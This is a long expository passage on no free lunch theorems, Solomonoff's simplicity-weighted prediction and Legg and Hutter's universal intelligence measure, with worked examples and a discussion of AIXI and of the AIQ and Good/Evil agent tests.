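A dial that turns smoothly has infinitely many settings, and an agent's life may have no fixed last step. Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud proved that the no free lunch result fails on continuous domains, such as the settings of that dial. In *No-Free-Lunch theorems in the continuum*, Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015) find a gap in the proof but accept the theorem, and they show that searchers can still tie when its assumptions don't hold. If an independent coin toss sets the value at each point between 0 and 1, all searchers tie because no value is evidence about any other. They also tie if the function is constant at a random height, because every point then has the same value.

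Of these two examples, only the constant function satisfies a mild technical condition called measurability, which the coin-toss function violates because it jumps everywhere. If a function's values have finite variance and all searchers tie, the values at every pair of points must be equally correlated, however far apart the points are. Measurability forces the correlation towards 1 as two points get closer together. The correlation is therefore 1 for every pair, so the values at any two points are equal with probability 1. Alabert and colleagues infer that every practical problem contains some information that would let a searcher beat blind search, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the searcher has that information.

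Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009), in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, attribute the theorems' failure on continuous domains to the framework of probability. Their version uses no weights. It compares the whole collection of value sequences that each searcher produces on a class, and it holds exactly when the class is closed, whatever the size of the domain. For infinite domains, they have to restrict the result to searchers that cover the domain efficiently, because a searcher that went through all the odd whole numbers first would never reach 2.

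The two approaches define no free lunch differently. In an example from Alabert and colleagues, a fair coin flip decides the function's value at every point except one, where 0 has a probability of 2/3. The set of possible functions is still closed under permutation, so Rowe and colleagues would count it as a no free lunch case. But a searcher looking for a 1 has a better chance on its first look if it avoids the biased point. Ranking agents by average performance requires probabilities, so the probabilistic definition is the relevant one for such rankings.

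For environments that never end, the natural extension of equal weights is to set each reward in an infinite list by a fair coin toss. Any particular list then has zero weight, because the chance of matching its first n entries is 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A deterministic environment is computable if some program produces its list. Programs are finite strings, so we can number them, and the lists they produce, 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any ε > 0, a long enough opening stretch of list 1 has a weight below ε/2, a stretch of list 2 has a weight below ε/4, and so on, so all the computable environments together weigh less than ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, their total weight is zero, and an agent's rewards in them make no difference to its average.

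This applies only to deterministic environments. If environments may involve chance, the coin-tossing environment is computable, and all agents have the same expected score in that environment alone.

Even without the uncomputable environments, infinitely many environments remain, and they cannot all have the same weight. But agents can still tie. Suppose each of the 64 two-step environments has a weight of 1/64 and gives no reward after the second step. All of them are computable, and every agent still earns an average of 1. So the need for unequal weights doesn't by itself guarantee a ranking.

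*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) compares methods for predicting infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, without assigning weights to the sequences. Suppose a method succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. After the last mistake, the rest of the sequence matches the method's predictions, so the method and the opening stretch up to that point determine the whole sequence. We can number the possible opening stretches, so we can also number the sequences on which the method succeeds. The set of all infinite sequences is too large to number, and in this sense every method fails on most of them. There is also no method that succeeds on every sequence where some other method succeeds. For any method, there is a sequence that contradicts every prediction it makes, and another method that simply recites that sequence makes no mistakes on it.

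### Are equal weights neutral?

Defenders of equal weights argue that if we know nothing about which problem we face, we have no reason to favour one over another. Their opponents reply that equal weights already amount to a strong belief about the world, because they imply that a lever that has produced a reward a thousand times in a row is no more likely than not to do so again.

Suppose someone gives a weight of 1% to the hypothesis that the lever always pays and 99% to the hypothesis that a fair coin toss decides each payment. After ten payments in a row, the first hypothesis has a weight of about 91%. Equal weights prevent this kind of learning by giving every regularity a tiny initial weight, which halves with each further step that the regularity covers. An agent that is merely unsure whether the world is regular would give regularities more initial weight than that.

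Whether weights are equal also depends on what we count. In the three-point example, we could give equal weight to each possible number of 1s instead of to each function. Then 000 and 111 have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six functions have 1/12 each. If the first two values are both 1, the third is 1 with a probability of 3/4. A learner that predicts the more common value so far, and guesses if neither is more common, is right about the third value 2/3 of the time. A learner that predicts the rarer value is right 1/3 of the time. Yet this weighting is block uniform, so all searchers still tie. The values seen so far are evidence of how common 1s are, which helps a learner, but not of where the remaining 1s are, which a searcher would need to know. Everitt and colleagues propose equality among the programs that could have generated a function. Coin tosses would then determine the program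 instead of the function, and simple functions would get more weight.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz tried to answer Hume without choosing weights. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), he defends meta-induction, which averages the predictions of the available methods, counting those with better track records more heavily. In a standard version, m methods make predictions over n rounds, penalties range from 0 to 1, and the penalty for an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the individual penalties. Meta-induction's average penalty then exceeds that of the best method by at most √(ln m / (2n)). With ten methods, that is about 0.11 after 100 rounds and 0.03 after 1,000. The guarantee holds for every possible sequence, even one designed to cause mistakes.

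Meta-induction comes close to dominance because, in the long run, it does at least as well as every method it draws on, in every world. But it may do badly if all of those methods do badly, and the guarantee doesn't cover methods it has no access to. The guarantee is consistent with the no free lunch theorems. Under fair-coin weights, every method that answers only 0 or 1 is right half the time in the long run, except on sequences whose total weight is zero. A defender of equal weights can accept the guarantee and still deny that it matters.

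Wolpert replied in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021). He accepts that meta-induction is a real free lunch, but says it comes from correlations between the errors of different methods, whereas the theorems compare only each method's average error. He also rejects the weighting he attributes to Schurz, which treats all frequencies as equally likely, as in the example with the number of 1s. According to Wolpert, thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it. If every possible number of molecules in the left half of a box were equally likely, 100 molecules would all be in that half about 1% of the time. If every arrangement is equally likely, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁰, which fits how gases behave. This is good evidence about molecules, but it doesn't establish equal weights for problems in general. Under such weights, past experiments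 would be no guide to new ones anyway.

Wolpert also argues that the theorems don't depend on believing in equal weights. Loosely speaking, as many weightings favour method A over method B as favour B over A. His earlier paper explains why by describing a learner's performance as an inner product, which means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Each list has one entry for every possible target function. Performance therefore depends on how well the learner is aligned with the actual weights, and averaging performance over many weightings gives the same result as using their average. If the collection of weightings favours no function, that average is equal weights, and every method ties again.

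This is consistent with the finding that closed classes are rare. Almost every class has a winner on some measure, but the winner differs between classes, and every class that favours searching from the right has a mirror image that favours searching from the left. Because closed classes are rare, a ranking usually exists once someone has specified the problems, but a different set of problems may give a different ranking. Someone who rejects equal weights for problems can also reject equal weights for the possible weightings, but will then have to defend a particular choice.

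*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that this regress is the lasting lesson of the theorems, even though the theorems don't apply under reasonable assumptions about the problems. Any procedure for choosing assumptions needs assumptions of its own. The paper connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out in 1955 that expecting the future to resemble the past doesn't specify in what respect. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 is consistent both with projecting the frequency, which gives 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next, and with projecting the alternation, which predicts 0.

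Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a way to justify some learning methods without settling the dispute over weights. They argue that the theorems assume a learner works from data alone, whereas many standard methods also use a model, which is a set of candidate rules supplied by the user. One can then justify such a method relative to its model. In the oatmeal example, the model might be that taste depends only on temperature, which leaves four rules. If one of them is true, a learner that picks the best-fitting rule needs only the tastes of one hot and one cold bowl to predict the other six correctly, while a learner that picks the worst-fitting rule gets all six wrong. If the model is false, the best-fitting rule may be no better than guessing.

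This is a good answer to the claim that all learning methods are equally unjustified. It helps less with ranking minds, because an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense is a complete policy that includes any model it uses. Two agents could apply the same method to different models, and which of them does better would still depend on how the environments are weighted.

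## Weighting problems by simplicity

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of three people who independently founded the theory of program length, proposed tossing coins to choose a program, instead of to choose each answer, as a way to make predictions. Choosing programs this way gives simple problems more weight, so some methods do better than others on average, and nobody has to list the problems that matter.

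### Random programs instead of random answers

Suppose that the reference machine reads its program one bit at a time and that a fair coin toss supplies each bit. No complete program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where a program ends. The chance that the tosses spell out a given 10-bit program is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The weight of a string x is the chance that the machine outputs x:

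m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over every program p with U(p) = x.

The shortest of these programs contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, where K(x) is its length. The longer ones together raise the total by at most a constant factor, which depends on the machine but not on x. Everitt and colleagues therefore define the weighting as 2^(−K(x)), scaled so that the weights add up to 1, and treat the coin-toss version as equivalent.

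Choosing a program by fair coin tosses makes some outputs far more likely than others. If the tosses determine a 1,000-bit string directly, every such string has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If they determine a program instead, and a 40-bit program prints 1,000 zeros, that string has a weight of at least 2⁻⁴⁰, which is only about one in a trillion but 2⁹⁶⁰ times as much as before. Every series of tosses that starts with those 40 bits produces the same output, so shorter programs take up a larger share of the possible series. An incompressible string has no short program, so its weight stays tiny.

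To predict the next bit of a sequence, we compare the weights of the possible continuations. After 1, 1, the sequence may become 110 or 111. Equal weights give each of these strings 1/8, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If instead 111 has a 2-bit program and 110 has a 5-bit one, and we ignore all longer programs, the weights are 1/4 and 1/32. The odds are then 8 to 1 in favour of a 1, a probability of about 89%.

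The preference gets stronger as the pattern continues. A program that prints 1s forever stays the same length, but one that prints 1s up to some position and then a 0 must also specify that position. For most positions near the millionth this takes about 20 bits, so after about a million 1s the odds against a 0 are roughly a million to one. The short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* relates the scheme to two old maxims. Occam's razor is the rule of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, and a principle named after Epicurus is to keep every explanation that fits. Solomonoff's predictor keeps them all and gives the simpler ones more weight.

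Suppose that a program of K bits produces the true sequence, and that this predictor always names whichever next bit has more weight behind it. It then makes at most K errors, even if the sequence is infinite. All the programs together start with a weight of at most 1. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because at least half was on programs that made the same wrong prediction. The true program is never eliminated, so the remaining weight can't fall below 2^(−K) and can halve at most K times. For example, if a program of 1,000 bits prints the binary digits of π, the predictor gets at most 1,000 of them wrong. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* describes this bound as tight, in a sense.

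Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves a similar bound for a predictor that states probabilities. If the true sequence has initial weight w, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong bits add up to at most ln(1/w). This follows because the probabilities p given to the right bits multiply to at least w, and each 1 − p is at most −ln p. With w = 2^(−K), the bound is K ln 2, or about 0.69K. When the source of the sequence involves chance, the predictor's probabilities converge to the true probabilities if some program can compute the true ones.

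### Labelling cases without feedback

A sequence predictor finds out the right answer after every guess, but a learner that labels cases gets all its examples at the start. A limit on total errors doesn't help such a learner if all the errors are still to come. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) examines what simplicity weights can do in this setting.

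Lattimore and Hutter take all strings of n bits as the cases, label each one 0 or 1, and hide a fixed number of the labels. They prove that under Solomonoff's weighting, if n is large enough, some learner has an average error below 1/2 on the hidden cases. Under equal weights, every learner's average error is exactly 1/2. Their learner predicts 1 for every hidden case if all the visible labels are 1. Otherwise it always answers 0 or always answers 1, since one of these policies must have an average error of at most 1/2. The gain comes from the rule that labels everything 1. As the number of cases grows, the weight of this rule stays above a fixed level, while the weight of any rule whose only exceptions are among the hidden cases shrinks to zero. They call the result "extremely weak" because it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

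Lattimore and Hutter get a stronger result for a specific learner, which finds the simplest labelling that agrees with all its examples and uses it to label the other cases. Suppose the cases are the 16 strings of four bits, and the true label is the first bit. If the examples are the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest labelling is probably 0 for everything, which is wrong on all eight remaining cases. If coin tosses decide which strings are examples, the learner will probably find the true rule. With only 16 cases, the result depends heavily on the reference machine, but they expect such effects to disappear with more than 1,000 cases on any natural machine.

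For randomly chosen examples they prove a bound on the error. When the examples are a small share θ of n cases, and the cases themselves are easy to describe, it is roughly

error ≤ 2K / (nθ),

where K is the complexity of the true rule given the cases. With a million cases, 100,000 examples and a rule of 1,000 bits, the learner mislabels at most about 2% of the rest. If the labels come from coin tosses, K is about a million and the bound is far above 1, so it says nothing. Nearly all rules are like this, which is why the result is consistent with the no free lunch theorem. No weighting enters the bound, because it holds for each rule separately. A weighting matters only for the question of how often the true rule will be simple.

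The proof assumes finitely many cases and labels, error-free labels, and examples chosen at random. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that even the best learner would do well with badly chosen examples. No computer can run their learner exactly, because no program can compute K for every string, but they suggest that standard compression programs could approximate K.

### Why searching gains less than predicting

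Simplicity weights also break the tie between searchers. Suppose a function is 1 at one of a million points and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a short program describes the function, and the program needn't get longer as more points are added. For some other point, the shortest program must have at least 19 bits, because there are fewer than a million shorter programs. The two functions are rearrangements of each other but have different weights, so the condition for a tie fails. Everitt and colleagues prove in this way that a free lunch exists in every search space above a certain size, which depends on the reference machine. They also prove it for one particular measure, the number of looks needed to find the maximum. Matthew Streeter had found a free lunch under the same weighting in 2003, but according to Everitt and colleagues his theorem relied on highly technical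 conditions.

They then show that the advantage is limited. For any searcher that a computer can run, a program can find a worst case by simulating the searcher on every function and printing one on which the searcher reaches the maximum last. The program consists of the searcher's code and some fixed instructions, so its length doesn't depend on the number of points, |X|. The worst function therefore has a weight of at least some constant c, and the searcher needs at least c|X| looks on average. If the searcher's code is 100 bits long, c is on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and Everitt and colleagues say that such a small constant is mainly of theoretical interest.

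Another of their arguments covers all searchers, including those no computer could run. Functions with a single 1, which they call needles in a haystack, are all fairly simple, because a program only has to specify where the 1 is. Under the universal distribution, these functions together have at least a fixed share of the weight, however many points there are. That share is spread evenly over the possible positions, so by Igel and Toussaint's formula any searcher looks at about half the points on average before it finds the needle. If the share were 1/1,000, the overall average would be at least 500 looks for a million points and 500,000 for a billion. Simplicity weights can therefore improve on blind search only by a constant factor, though the factor may be large.

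The same functions show why prediction gains more. On a needle function with a million points, a predictor that goes through the points in order and always predicts 0 makes one error, while a searcher has to check about 500,000 points on average to find the 1. The general pattern is enough to predict nearly every value, but it doesn't show where the highest one is. A predictor can also keep using what it has learned, because its sequence never ends. A searcher has a limited number of points and has to choose between learning more about the function and trying the most promising point. Favouring simple problems therefore doesn't by itself guarantee large differences in score between minds, because some simple problems are hard for all of them.

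### Simplicity in real data and in neural networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, argue that real data are simple and that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical parameters, are biased toward simple data too. They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 GB, counting the program needed to unpack them. If all possible datasets of the same size were equally likely, the chance of compressing the reviews that far would be less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987. Shuffling the contents first made the compressed reviews more than twice as large and the compressed speech 16% larger, which shows that much of the compression depended on the order of the contents.

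To test whether a learner can cope with data it wasn't designed for, they used a small convolutional network, a kind of neural network built to find patterns among neighbouring pixels. They gave it tables on subjects such as clicks and airline delays, turning each feature into one pixel of an image. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other, but the network still predicted the labels well. A theoretical bound based on how far the trained network can be compressed accounts for most of its accuracy.

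They also tested language models, which are networks that predict text, on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15, ... as i counts up from 0. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer. This resembles Solomonoff's weighting, but GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of text and may have learned the preference for simplicity from it.

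Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tried untrained copies of the earlier model GPT-2, with random parameters. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits from each model and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The average was 98.36 for coin tosses, 98.00 for the smallest untrained model, 60.81 for the same model after training, and 46.34 for the largest trained model. The untrained model's preference for simple sequences is statistically clear but very small, so on this measure nearly all of the trained models' preference came from the training text.

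In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues give better evidence of a bias toward simple rules before training. They studied the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) rules that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. They set a network's parameters at random 100 million times, recorded which rule it expressed each time, and found that a rule's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, as measured by a compression method. For one type of network, they could weaken this bias by drawing the parameters from a wider range.

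They then trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. When the true rule was simple, the network with the strong preference did well and the one with the weaker preference did much worse. Both did badly on very complex rules. Even under the weaker preference, the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complex rules, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. To keep complex rules from outweighing simple ones, the probability of each rule must fall about as fast as the number of rules rises, as it does under Solomonoff's weighting.

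Goldblum and colleagues also want to show that one learner can replace several specialised ones. They combined GoogLeNet, a small image network, with a larger one, either ViT or Swin, and added a penalty for relying on the larger network. The table shows the percentage of test images that each learner classified correctly. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are relatively small datasets, and ImageNet is much larger.

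| Learner | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| GoogLeNet + ViT | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| Swin | 74.7 | 64.2 | 83.6 |
| GoogLeNet + Swin | 93.8 | 75.4 | 83.2 |

The combinations come close to the better of their two parts in every column, although GoogLeNet with ViT is three points behind GoogLeNet alone on CIFAR-100. This is a useful result about dataset size, but all three datasets consist of images, so it shows little about how one learner would do in different domains. The experiment with tables is more relevant to that question.

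Another of their arguments concerns choosing a learner by cross-validation. They calculate that if someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best, there is a probability above 99% that its error rate on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the held-back ones. So choosing the best of many models causes little overfitting. The guarantee requires the new examples to come from the same source as the held-back ones, but it doesn't require that source to be simple. If the labels were coin tosses, the chosen model would be wrong about half the time on both sets, and the guarantee would still hold. Simplicity is needed for any of the models to predict well.

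### Is the preference for simplicity justified?

Compressible datasets are strong evidence that equal weights do not describe the data people have collected. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove this for real datasets in general. Researchers also tend to collect data in which they expect to find a pattern, which biases the sample towards compressible data.

Even a perfect sample of past data would not solve Hume's problem. The hypothesis that simple continuations are usually right until the end of this year and usually wrong afterwards fits the data as well as the hypothesis that they will go on being usually right. Rejecting the first hypothesis as needlessly complicated already relies on Occam's razor, so it is circular to argue from the past success of simplicity to its future success.

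Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that the bound on prediction errors avoids the circle. The bound is a theorem and doesn't appeal to past success, but it assumes that some program can produce the sequence, or at least compute the probabilities behind it. That is also an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg quotes a quip by the statistician Schervish that nature, as far as Schervish knows, isn't subject to the computational limits of statisticians.

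Sterkenburg's other point is more damaging to Occam's razor, because it holds even under that assumption. The guarantee requires only that the true sequence start with some positive weight, so it doesn't depend on giving simpler sequences more weight. Suppose we swap the weights of the 2-bit and 5-bit programs, so that the longer one gets 1/4 and the shorter one 1/32. The predictor then makes at most two errors if the longer program is the true one and at most five if the shorter one is. Any other reshuffling also leaves the number of errors finite for every computable sequence. Sterkenburg concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to the explanation of why the predictor succeeds.

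Weights can't favour complexity without limit, though. They add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,000 programs can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. Since there are infinitely many programs, the weights must eventually shrink as programs get longer. But the weights can still put any finite number of hypotheses in any order, and in practice people choose among a finite number.

Solomonoff's predictor also can't run on any computer. An argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 explains why. For every predictor there is a sequence on which all its predictions are wrong, and if the predictor is computable, a program can print that sequence. So no computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences. Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for induction systems, and others have tried to approximate it. Sterkenburg objects that every computable method counts as an approximation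 for some choice of reference machine, so advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable method.

The choice of machine is also a problem, because a machine on which 110 has the shorter program would favour a 0 after 1, 1. Defenders can reply that the predictions of different machines converge as more data come in, and that approximations are good enough to answer the complaint about computability. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that they can't give both replies, because no computable approximation converges as the ideal predictors do. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) finds that some simple patterns are improbable on machines less powerful than a universal one. If real processes resemble such machines, simpler hypotheses are still often more likely, but the case for preferring them is weaker.

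Lattimore and Hutter accept that a preference for simplicity is a bias, but call it a universal one, because it favours no particular style of structured problem. They consider random problems no more interesting than predicting coin tosses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the assumption of a computable source as "a very weak assumption". Even without that assumption, if the predictor gives a computable rival a weight of 1/1,024, its total loss exceeds the rival's by at most 10 bits on every sequence, including those that no program can produce. This is a good answer to Schervish, because the statisticians' own methods are computable even if the process generating the data is not.

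Hutter also argues that some common alternatives can never become confident of a general law. Suppose we give equal weight to every frequency of 1s between 0 and 1. After 1,000 1s in a row, the chance that the next 1,000 bits are all 1s is 1,001/2,001, or about half. But the chance that every later bit is a 1 is zero, however long the run. Solomonoff's weighting gives the law "always 1" some weight from the start, so the law's probability rises towards 1 as the run continues.

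These are good reasons to reject equal weights, and they show how little one has to assume to learn from experience. But they support any weighting that gives every program some weight, so they don't show that simpler hypotheses should get more weight. The difference hardly matters for a predictor with endless data, because either kind of weighting leads to only finitely many errors on a computable sequence. It could matter a great deal for an agent whose early mistakes have lasting consequences.

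## One number for every agent: Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Unlike a predictor's guesses, which have no effect on the sequence being predicted, an agent's actions can change what happens to it afterwards. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) applied Solomonoff's preference for short programs to environments that respond to actions. This gives every possible agent a score, and therefore puts all agents in a total order. They defended the formula against objections in a longer paper the following year.

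### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π, written with the Greek capital upsilon, as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. An environment may involve chance as long as a program can compute the probabilities. The weights add up to at most 1, so every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

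V stands for the "ability to achieve goals" in their informal definition, and the sum over E stands for the "wide range of environments". The informal definition doesn't mention simplicity. Legg and Hutter add it partly because the weights have to be unequal anyway, and partly because they regard Occam's razor as part of intelligence. On an intelligence test, the right answer for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. If simple environments count for more, agents that expect the simple continuation score higher on average.

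Legg and Hutter limit the total reward instead of discounting later rewards, which is the more common method. If each cycle reduces a reward's value by 5%, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 after ten cycles and as 0.004 after a hundred, so the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Someone would have to choose the rate, and for any rate there are tasks that require looking further ahead.

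One of their examples of an environment that meets the limit is a playground slide. In cycle k, resting at the bottom earns 2^(−k−4) and climbing earns nothing, but an agent that has just climbed earns 2^(−k) by sliding down. An agent that always rests earns 1/16 in total, while one that climbs whenever it can earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3. A slow start can lose most of that reward. If an agent rests for ten cycles and then climbs whenever it can, it earns about 0.0628, barely more than the 0.0625 it would earn by never climbing. In other environments the rewards come later, but most delays of around 1,000 cycles take about ten bits to specify, which divides the environment's weight by about 1,000.

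### From a chess computer to AIXI

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low universal intelligence. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that records the rewards that followed each action after each observation. This learner takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. They expect a longer memory to raise the learner's score, and planning two steps ahead to raise it further. They argue for this order informally and admit that such comparisons are usually hard to prove for more complex agents. They don't rank people, but they note that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and wonder whether people would score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

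AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by giving every environment its simplicity weight. After each observation and reward, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of that result in that environment, so the weight drops to zero if the result was impossible there. AIXI then calculates the expected reward of every possible plan under the current weights and takes the first step of the best one.

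Suppose there are only two environments, each lasting two steps. One has a 2-bit program and gives a reward of 0.5 each time the agent goes left. The other has a 4-bit program and gives the same reward for going right. AIXI goes left first and switches if it gets nothing, so it scores 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 0.5, or about 0.28. An agent that goes right first and switches if it gets nothing scores 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/16 × 1, or about 0.19. The second agent learns just as well, but AIXI scores higher because its first guess is correct in the environment with more weight.

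An agent's universal intelligence equals its expected reward in a single combined environment, where chance first picks an ordinary environment according to the simplicity weights and the agent then acts without knowing which one it is in. (Alexander's proof that no single environment is enough doesn't apply here, because it excludes chance.) AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this expected reward, so it ranks first. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived their measure from an ordering that Hutter had built around AIXI, so the top rank is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Hutter provided better evidence by proving that AIXI's performance approaches the optimum in every environment where any general agent's can. But AIXI, like Solomonoff's predictor, can't run on any computer.

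### The reply to the no free lunch objection

Edmonds argued that the no free lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply, because they don't give all environments equal weight.

Their conclusion is right, although unequal weights alone don't guarantee it, as block-uniform weightings show. Simplicity weights break the tie because they give a regular environment more weight than most scrambled versions of it. In the 64 two-step environments from earlier, the policy that switches after a failure averaged 1.25 in the four consistent ones and 0.98 in the other sixty. If the four consistent environments together get half the weight instead of 1/16, this policy averages about 1.12, while always going left averages 1.00 and switching after a reward averages 0.88.

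Legg and Hutter concede that a more general no free lunch theorem might limit how high agents can score even under simplicity weights, though they knew of no such result. Such a theorem could apply only to computable agents, since AIXI faces no such limit, and they say it would suggest that their definition is too broad. They add that if feasible machines' scores had an upper limit and people scored above it, something in people would have to be uncomputable.

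However, no theorem can show that all computable agents score at least a fixed amount below AIXI. Some finite set of environments carries all but a thousandth of the total weight, and AIXI collects nearly all the reward it will ever get in them within a finite number of cycles. Actions and perceptions come from finite sets, so only finitely many histories are possible up to that point, and a finite table can list AIXI's action for each. An agent that follows this table is computable and scores almost as high as AIXI. The table would be enormous, and nobody knows how to fill it in, but Legg and Hutter accept that even a gigantic look-up table counts as intelligent if it performs well enough. A theorem of the kind they had in mind would therefore have to concern agents of limited size or speed.

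### How much the simplest environments count

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. Their weights are then 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64.

| Environment | Weight | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.247 | 0.220 |
| Plain average | | 0.47 | 0.80 |

G ranks above H, even though H does far better in two of the three environments. The simplest environment accounts for 91% of G's score. Even perfect results in the other two would raise H's score only to 0.228.

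Critics can object that a measure meant to cover a wide range of environments depends mostly on a few of the simplest. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the shortest programs contribute by far the most, but they argue that an agent unable to exploit even a trivial regularity shouldn't be able to make up for it by playing chess well. This is a good answer for a specialist like Deep Blue. But H does reasonably well in the simplest environment and very well in the others, and most people would call it the more general of the two.

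The example exaggerates the problem by including only one environment at each level of complexity. There are more long programs than short ones, so the environments at one level can together carry a good deal of weight even if each carries very little. A working version of the measure can show how much weight they carry in practice.

### A test made of random programs

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the formula into a test that a computer can run. The test avoids calculating K by generating programs at random, symbol by symbol. Short programs come up more often this way, so they need no further weighting, and the agent's score is its average reward. Legg and Veness call this score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

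Legg and Veness's reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight instructions, such as moving to the next memory cell or adding 1 to the current one. They add a ninth, which writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program can read the agent's actions so far, and it returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They discard programs that lack an instruction to read or to write, and programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also replace the limit on total reward with a fixed number of cycles.

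Every program runs twice, the second time with the sign of each reward reversed. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way both times, apart from chance, so its gains and losses cancel and its expected score is zero. An agent therefore has to respond to its rewards to score above zero, whereas under the original formula it can gain from a lucky habit, as when AIXI happened to start on the better side.

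Legg and Veness tested six agents:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq keeps track of the average reward for each action and ignores observations.
- Q(0) is the basic form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every step.
- Q(λ) also gives credit for a reward to earlier actions.
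- HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a rough approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

They tested every agent except the much slower MC-AIXI on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 cycles per program, the scores rose in the order of this list. With fewer cycles, every learner scored lower. MC-AIXI lost its place at the top because it learns slowly, but the others kept their order. So the ranking depends partly on how long the agents have to learn. Changing the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20 made little difference to the pattern. Letting MC-AIXI simulate more futures consistently raised its score.

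The order matches what Legg and Veness expected, which is some evidence that the score isn't arbitrary. But several of these agents are refinements of the one before. If a refinement helps in most environments and rarely hurts, almost any weighting will produce the same order. Comparing agents with different strengths, like G and H, would be a harder test. Legg and Veness say no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct, and they had tried only one reference machine.

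On this machine, the simplest environments count heavily but don't alone determine an agent's score. Of 200,000 programs that met Legg and Veness's conditions, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Programs of fewer than five symbols didn't produce very interesting environments, while many of those with 30 seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

### People and Q-learning on the same tasks

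Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave people and a Q-learning program the same generated tasks in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), using a simplified form of a test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010).

Each exercise takes place in a space of cells with randomly chosen connections. Two characters, Good and Evil, move around it in a repeating pattern. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, so an agent does well if it works out which is which and follows Good. An agent that moves at random has an expected reward of 0. A full test has seven exercises, from three cells and 20 steps up to nine cells and 80 steps. The human participants saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so that appearance would not reveal which character was Evil.

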